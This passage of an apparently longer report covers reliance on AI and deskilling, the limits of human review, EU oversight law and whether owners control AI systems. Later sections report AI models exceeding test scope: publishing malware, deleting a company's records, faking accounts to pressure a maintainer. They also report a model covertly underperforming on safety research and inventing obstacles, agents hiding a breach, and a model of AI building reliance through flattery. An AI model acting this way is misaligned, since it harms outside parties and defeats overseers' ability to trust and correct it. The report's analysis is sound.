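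The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing participants before any of them had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group against 77%). The AI group still skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. The evidence that people perform worse unaided after using AI is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they give up sooner is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

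How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who wanted to finish quickly may have copied answers and also tried less hard at the end. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and the session took about 15 minutes. Irritation at losing the AI could explain some of the effect, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

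Longer studies suggest the same thing but have other weaknesses. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by about 15 points. Wilkins' *Study Finds AI Use Eats Away at Users' Confidence* reports a survey-type finding that people who relied heavily on AI were less confident in their own reasoning, while those who edited and questioned its output were more confident. This is a correlation, and people who are already insecure may rely on AI more. If AI does have this effect, it could make people more confident in their answers even as they lose confidence in their own reasoning.

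*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence from professional work. It studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. It compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this fall as about 6%, but it is 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

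All the doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But nobody assigned AI to some centres and withheld it from others, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second, counting those with AI. Hurried doctors miss more. Liu and colleagues class the study as correlational. Losing this much skill within three months would also be surprisingly fast, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off.

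Trials of AI tutors in 2026 produced conflicting results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used an AI tutor, and that the tutor added little to the small gains from Khan Academy's ordinary lessons. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

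These trials tested different tutors on students of different ages, so they do not directly contradict one another. A plausible explanation for the different results is that AI helps students learn when it gives them extra practice but harms their learning when it replaces practice. Teachers in Sierra Leone directed how students used the tutor, while a university student with a deadline may just want the answer. This explanation fits an earlier trial cited by Liu and colleagues, in which secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and a version that guided them step by step reduced the harm. However, the explanation came after the results, and testing it would require a trial that varies the style of tutoring within the same schools.

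### The study that would settle the question

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and the longer studies were small or lacked a randomly assigned comparison group. A better study would follow several thousand people for at least two years while they made decisions that mattered to them. It would randomly assign them to work without AI, to see the AI's recommendation before deciding, or to record their own decision before seeing the recommendation. The AI would make its ordinary mistakes, and the researchers would add a few known errors in cases where they could reverse the decision before it hurt anyone.

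The researchers would need to count separately how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. People who were learning when to trust the system would accept more of its correct recommendations and fewer of its errors, while people who were becoming too deferential would accept more of both, including errors they could have caught at the start. Every six months, all participants would also take a test without AI. They would know about it in advance and earn money for correct answers, so that surprise or lack of effort would not be mistaken for lost skill. The study would need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 75% to 72% if each person answered a single question, and fewer if each answered many.

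Personal decisions need a different measure because they have no known correct answer to check against. Researchers could ask people some months later whether they still stood by their decisions, and compare those who had consulted an AI with those who had talked to a friend. Someone misled by a chatbot might still be satisfied, so researchers would also have to check the facts that person had relied on.

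The hardest part of the study would be keeping one group away from AI for two years when more than a billion people use it. Models would also change during that time, and a result for one system might not hold for its successor. Employers can avoid some of these problems because they decide when to introduce a system at work. A benefits office with twenty teams could test them all, randomly choose ten to get the system first, and compare the two groups' unaided decisions a year later.

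## Whether human review still works as systems improve

If caseworkers sometimes accept bad advice, their office can have someone review each decision before it takes effect. Many organisations depend on such review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. But a better machine can make its reviewers less effective, which engineers knew long before today's AI.

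In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Operators who only watch lose skill, so a formerly experienced one may handle the process like a beginner. They also have to take over when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

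Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. In a benefits office, caseworkers would get the claims with contradictory medical evidence and lose the simple ones from which they had learned the rules. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asking the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator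 training.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Visual search experiments have since found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. When targets are rare, people can still tell them from their surroundings, but they want more evidence before they report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

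Studies of people who review AI's work are closer to judging a forty-page file than studies of people looking for knives in X-ray images. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Alertness may fade after a single correct task, though eleven tasks from six people are very little evidence.

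Doctors did no better in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* recounts that 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply with an error.

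Expertise helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced readers from 80% to 20%.

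Reviewers can miss most errors even when errors are common, as they were in all three studies. None of the studies varied how often the AI erred, so the evidence that rarity itself makes people miss more still comes mainly from research on visual search.

### How a better machine can bring little gain

Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims with a system that errs in 5% of them, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They correct 400 and miss 100, so 1% of claims end in a wrong decision. The office then buys a system that errs in only 1% of claims, but its reviewers relax and catch only 20% of the errors. They correct 20 and miss 80, so 0.8% of claims still end in a wrong decision. The new system makes 80% fewer errors, but the number of wrong decisions falls by only 20%. Reviewers now read 500 files for each error they catch, up from 25.

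A smaller improvement could even do harm. If the new system erred in 2% of claims and reviewers still caught only 20% of its errors, 1.6% of decisions would be wrong. But once a system errs in fewer than 1% of claims, it does better than the old arrangement even without human review.

The assumed fall from 80% to 20% is also steeper than the one in the visual search experiment, where the share of targets found fell from 93% to 70% as targets became 50 times rarer. Misses per image became about 12 times rarer. If human reviewers' detection rate fell only that much, a better machine would still greatly reduce the number of missed errors, though by less than the fall in its own error rate.

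Reviewers may also have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI's draft. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, while a missed one leads to a loss of 600 minutes later. Checking is worth continuing while the chance that an error remains is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If the system errs in 5% of drafts, the worker should check for about nine minutes and will catch 83% of errors. If it errs in 1%, the worker should check for less than a minute and will catch 15%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out wrong.

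These figures are close to those in the illustration, but nobody's attention has lapsed. The office has used its gain to save time, about eight minutes per draft. Whether it checks drafts depends largely on whose time it counts. If a wrong refusal takes 500 minutes of the claimant's time and 100 of the office's, and the office counts only its own, the threshold rises to 5.6% and the office would not check even the worse system.

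In this model, when a system errs in more than about 8.5% of drafts, a worker who thinks it errs ten times less often than it does loses 33.5 minutes per draft, with the harm from missed errors counted as lost time. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

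### Sending only doubtful cases to people

An office can ask people to read only the cases in which the system has low confidence. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The table continues the illustration with the system that errs in 1% of 10,000 claims, on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors when one file in every 12 or 13 contains an error, and 20% when one in a hundred does.

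| What people read | Files read | Errors in those files | Errors caught | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| The least confident tenth, if confidence tracks error well | 1,000 | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| The least confident tenth, if confidence is unrelated to error | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 98 |

Reviewers can cut wrong decisions by a third by reading a tenth of the files, but only if the system's confidence scores are useful. Otherwise, their review achieves almost nothing. The most accurate agent in Princeton's reliability tests was hardly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures, so an office cannot assume the scores will be useful. Accuracy doesn't show how much review a system needs, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability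 target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Confidence also fails to reveal errors when a system has misinterpreted a rule, because the system will apply the wrong rule confidently. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates review of payments in the main US food-benefit programme, including types of error that AI cannot detect. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of some unflagged cases raised the number to 25.

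Such sampling may also keep reviewers alert. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes sending people some of the cases that software would normally handle alone, but has not tested whether this works. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short blocks with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report targets, even in later blocks where targets were rare. An office could get a similar effect from reliance drills, which use planted errors. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The office should therefore tell staff that some files are tests.

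### Two medical studies

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

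Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, while clearing healthy women equally well and having less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings, the trial's main measure, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a much larger change than the fall in cancers between screenings. Some of the extra tumours might not have caused trouble for years.

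Cancer is rare in screening, so the trial is good evidence that human review can be useful even when reviewers seldom find a problem. The AI changed how many people read each scan, but at least one person always did. The trial shows that adding AI improved on radiologists working without it. No group used AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on what AI would have done by itself. It also did not test whether radiologists who had used AI could still read scans as well without it.

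A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 compared the company's AI diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, with a group of generalist physicians. The system uses several AI agents that check one another's conclusions. Both the system and the physicians worked through written cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36.1%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

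Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the exchanges were simulated. If a file lacked a test result, the software could make one up. Clinicians who checked 71 of the emergency cases corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. The study did not measure whether patients got better, and no doctor reviewed the system's diagnoses. Even so, a gap this large raises the question of what a doctor's review would achieve.

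### When adding a person lowers accuracy

The illustration assumed that reviewers never overturn a correct decision, but real ones do. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a reviewer puts right, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer raises accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If a system errs 5% of the time, a reviewer who corrects 80% of its errors still lowers overall accuracy by overturning more than about one in 24 of its correct decisions. If the system errs 1% of the time and the reviewer corrects 20% of its errors, that threshold falls to one in 495. A doctor who corrected a third of MAI-DxO's mistakes on the difficult cases would still lower overall accuracy by overturning more than about 7% of its correct diagnoses.

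AI can help most when it assists people with checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that points reviewers to the relevant passages in court cases where the person sued has not responded. With it, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of a debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They also raised fewer mistaken objections, with no sign that they missed more real problems. In this task, a person compares a detail such as a date with a document, which is far easier than judging a whole decision.

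An office could instead have a second AI review the first. Pan and colleagues note that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so their agreement may mean little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI reviewers were bad at noticing what a clinical note had left out. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of the time.

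### What a reviewer adds besides accuracy

Even a reviewer who does not improve accuracy gives a claimant someone who must answer for the decision. A tribunal can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim, and her manager can discipline her for ignoring evidence. Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems that ran without them.

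A reviewer can also refuse to apply a cruel or unlawful rule. If thirty caseworkers had separately refused to sign Robodebt's demands, their managers would have had to deal with a dispute, even though the software was doing what officials wanted.

Both benefits require the reviewer to have real authority. A caseworker with two minutes per file and a target for approvals cannot explain or resist a decision, but she can still be blamed for it. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst types of job because it is very boring, carries great responsibility, and gives workers no chance to learn or maintain the skills it requires. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

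If the aim is accountability, the office might do better to remove the reviewer from routine claims and give claimants a quick appeal to an official who has time to read the file and the power to change the result. This would not help people who never appeal, so the office would still need to check a sample of decisions itself.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some that control access to public services, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard the system's output or stop it, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 14 Human Oversight*. When a system identifies someone biometrically, two competent people must separately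 confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although *Article 14* allows exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly. This exemption is narrower for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by the end of 2030, according to Soares (2026) in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, written before the amendment passed. Critics quoted in that article fear that companies will rush risky systems to market before the rules apply.

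Nobody yet knows whether the oversight duties work, and it may stay hard to tell. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Awareness of a system's limits may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues told the programmers in their study at the start that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, and most hidden defects still got through. Clearer displays may also help less than hoped. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them more accurate.

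Showing reviewers their own results may teach them more than warnings do. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had done, the programmers fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, although practice could explain some of the gain. Regulators could require offices to plant known errors, tell reviewers which ones they missed, and publish the share they caught. Publishing that share would make it hard for an office to describe its oversight as effective if its reviewers caught one planted error in five.

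## Whether owners and rulers control the AI they use

A reviewer checks one decision at a time, but a ministry or company that relies on AI also needs its systems to follow orders when nobody is checking. The views differ on whether they will. Writers who expect a few people to gain control assume that AI will obey somebody, and obedient AI strengthens whoever commands it. If AI disobeys, it threatens owners and rulers along with everyone else, especially those who rely on it most. Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to notice disobedience and correct it. The gradual disempowerment thesis depends least on whether AI obeys, because people could lose influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

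### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), examines this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. An AGI with goals of its own might seize control from humanity, since power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that shared its operators' goals would not do this, but the operators could use it to subjugate everyone else. Carrying out a long and complicated plan with AI requires a system that reliably does what its operators intend, so research that makes AI controllable also makes it more useful to a would-be dictator.

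An AI system is always aligned with somebody, so in principle, aligning it with everyone whose interests matter would leave nobody out to be harmed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but doubt it would hold in practice, because people with enough access to a model can retrain it. A small amount of further training can cheaply undo a company's safety training. They also quote Anthropic researchers, who acknowledged in 2022 that their method for training harmless models would make it easier to train harmful ones.

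The distinction between static and dynamic alignment is especially relevant to rulers. A statically aligned system keeps its owner's original goals even if the owner's goals later change, while a dynamically aligned system changes with its owner. Suppose a president has a system trained to defend the constitution and five years later decides to stay in office illegally. The static system would still defend the constitution, while the dynamic one would help the president. But the static system might also resist an honest successor who wanted to correct a mistake in its training. Safety researchers often want AI that people can correct, but anyone who gains control of such a system can also redirect it.

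Partial success could bring both dangers at once. A system might follow instructions well enough to help with an attack but be easily tricked into ignoring its safety training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore favour measures that reduce both risks, such as outside assessments before release, clear liability for harm and less racing between companies. They also recommend research on keeping a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

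The argument assumes an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity, which makes both outcomes catastrophic by definition. The same trade-off may exist for weaker systems, with less at stake. The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns misalignment in these weaker systems.

### Models that went beyond their instructions

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then gained access to a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, and deleted some of the company's records.

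The models had access to real systems because a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its public models, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

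The models' use of that access was misaligned. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let the task continue, and that the models had been reckless. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. In reruns with stronger evidence, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

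The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a misconfiguration cannot explain this incident, although the safeguards were again switched off.

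In August AISI could not be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the attack in simulation and added information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they sampled, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When they added a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

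A general would not accept a subordinate who ignored one such order in eight, though a direct order might have been more effective here. The researchers had put the prohibition in the model's summary of its earlier work. However, six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where their own output stated that attacking would cause harm. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, but its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was undergoing a test of its alignment, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

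The problem varies widely between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%. Different tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders, so an owner who relied on one test could choose the wrong model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulations, Astra completed an attack on an outside party in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra completed such attacks much less often when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

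Models from the same company can also differ widely, so a customer cannot judge a model by the company that made it. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack, so these figures do not show how often it would happen in ordinary office work.

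### A model that did less than its owner asked

Owners can also lose control when a system covertly does a job badly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done this to the company's own staff. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matching tasks presented as research on AI capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

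OpenAI made this artificial comparison because of problems in real work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI at length and recounts that researchers had seen Astra abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. One project was stuck for days until the staff switched to another model. In 0.25% of safety requests in everyday use, Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. The true rate may be higher, because most of the gap in the coding tasks remained when OpenAI excluded the runs with such a decision.

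The most likely cause is excessive caution. Much safety research looks dangerous, for example when it involves training a model to evade a monitor. The gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 0.75 when OpenAI excluded all runs in which Astra's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, though it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the reasoning. OpenAI said a model that sees a safety risk in a task should state its limits openly or refuse.

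Officials have long let work stall on orders they dislike, and this has sometimes protected the public. Astra's behaviour had a similar effect, but nobody at OpenAI had decided which orders it should resist, and the people it obstructed were trying to make AI safer. Neither a dictator nor the dictator's opponents could rely on such a system.

### What the incidents do not show

None of these findings shows an AI system seeking political power. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. Other cases did involve deception. Mythos 5 used fake accounts in AISI's test, and the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Even so, the reports describe agents that broke rules while trying to finish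 a job.

A servant without ambitions can still do a ruler great damage. In 1170 four knights heard that Henry II of England was furious with Archbishop Thomas Becket, assumed he wanted Becket dead, and killed the archbishop in his own cathedral. Henry later did public penance. If an army's AI system broke into a neighbouring country's network to complete a training exercise, the army might find it equally hard to convince others that nobody had ordered the attack.

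The incidents are also poor evidence of how AI would respond to an order to help someone seize a country. The models that attacked outsiders were pursuing a task they had been given, and went too far. Such a system might help with a takeover just as aggressively, although its actions might eventually expose the plot.

The lack of political ambition in these cases is only limited reassurance, because a developer's checks can miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It later tested new monitors on the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, the evaluation group, to investigate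 the incidents independently.

Anthropic also reports that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at Astra's launch that progress in intelligence "does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to Bensinger. OpenAI had told two members of Congress that week that it was developing ways to shut its models down automatically. A shutdown would help if an agent were visibly out of control, but not if its owner saw nothing wrong.

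### A ruler with one adviser

A ruler could also lose control to a system that never touches a computer network and only gives advice. The mathematician Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how this could happen to anyone who consults the same AI repeatedly. Let *ε* be the share of the time that the person follows the advice. The rest of the time, they do what they would have done anyway. After each message, reliance changes from *ε* to

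(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades.

The AI in the model is rewarded only with the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which does not build reliance, or a slightly less helpful message that does, perhaps by flattering the user. The second option costs it an amount *c* of approval now. But people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly, so each unit of reliance adds *α* to approval in every later round. If approval one round ahead is worth *γ* times as much as approval now, building reliance pays in an open-ended relationship when

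*γ* > *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*)).

Oberman's example uses *α* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *η* = 0.01, *δ* = 0 and *γ* = 0.95, which is above the threshold of about 0.91. A message that builds reliance at the start of a conversation lowers approval by 0.1, then raises it by 0.01 in each later round, discounted by 5% a round. Over 15 rounds the gains total 0.097, so the AI does better by simply being helpful, but over 16 rounds they total 0.102 and it does better by building reliance. With no limit on the conversation, the formulas imply that the AI would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47% of the time. If *γ* were 0.99, it would continue until the person followed its advice about 90% of the time.

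The main result is that testing an AI adviser once, before anyone uses it, cannot limit how much control a person eventually loses to it, because reliance starts low and grows through use. Checking each message does not help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do. An enforced cap on reliance limits further losses. Frequent resets of the AI's memory can remove the AI's incentive to build reliance, provided they also return the user's reliance to a low level. Neither measure reverses the effects of decisions the person has already made on the AI's advice.

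Oberman does not discuss rulers, but the model suggests that a ruler who keeps one adviser for decades is in an especially weak position, because the adviser has time to profit from the ruler's reliance. Harari warns autocrats about an AI that manipulates its master, but a system trained to please would be enough to create this reliance. An aide who inspected every report might find each one accurate and sensible, while the ruler gradually stopped asking anyone else for advice.

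A constitution could set something like a cap by reserving certain decisions, such as arrests, for people who do not use the AI. Term limits could act as a reset, as long as the next leader did not inherit the habit of deferring to it. An autocrat can abolish both, and may do so on the AI's recommendation. Consulting a second AI might expose bad advice, but if approval shaped that one too, it would have the same incentive to make itself indispensable.

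This result describes the best strategy for an imagined adviser and does not show that any real system follows it. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as good leaders presumably do. Its assumption that approval rises with reliance has some support from Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude, in which users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. Nobody has tested that assumption among presidents.

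### Developer, customer and state

"Owner" can mean the company that developed a model, the customer that uses it or the state that governs both, and each has a different kind of control over the model.

| Who | What they control | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in limits, updates and access | Training produces behaviour that nobody intended |
| Customer | Instructions, data and connections to other systems | The developer changes the model or withdraws it |
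| State | Laws, export rules and its own purchases | It can ban a model more easily than make one obey |

A state can control who has access to an AI model. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access to them, as Kumari reports. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, and Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organisations. A foreign government that had built its intelligence service around Mythos 5 would have lost access to it because of a decision in Washington, however reliably the model had followed instructions.

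Controlling who can use a model does not guarantee control over what it does. AISI, a British state body, had a legitimate reason to run Mythos 5 but could not keep it within the intended limits of the test. Anthropic, which trained the model, had not anticipated such behaviour.

The developer decides in advance whose instructions should prevail when they conflict. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Earlier versions set out a chain of command that put OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that had built a product on the model, then the user's. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency,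 and care. Models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

Suppose a benefits office uses one of these models, and a minister orders it to reject every claimant from a town that voted for the opposition. If the order falls outside OpenAI's boundaries, the model should disobey, whatever the minister's formal authority. That would protect the claimants, but a private company would have limited what an elected government could do. If the order falls within the boundaries, the model would ordinarily follow it despite a claimant's objections. OpenAI also wants its more capable models to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, so a minister who gave vague orders would leave more of the decision to the model.

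The Model Spec describes what OpenAI intends, which may differ from what its models do. It lists honesty as a value, yet six days after announcing the new version, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had been withholding help from OpenAI staff without telling them. A government that disliked OpenAI's boundaries could try to force the company to remove them, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list such coercion as one route to misuse. But the government would still have to rely on the same engineers and training methods, which had not yet produced a model that reliably did what OpenAI wanted.

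## Whether power is becoming more concentrated

A government that cannot train its own AI depends on a company that can, which may mean that companies are gaining power over states. "Concentration" here can refer to ownership, dependence or political control. Ownership is concentrated when a few people hold most of an asset, as when one family owns every bakery in a town. Customers are dependent when they have no alternative. The town's residents don't depend on the family if they can bake at home, but a hospital depends on the only maker of a drug even if a million pensioners own its shares. Political control is the power to make and enforce rules for everyone else. Each can lead to the others, but a figure for one is weak evidence about the others.

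### Who owns the chips and the companies

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate does not capture every owner, and the true share may be lower if it misses many small ones. All five were large technology companies long before the AI boom.

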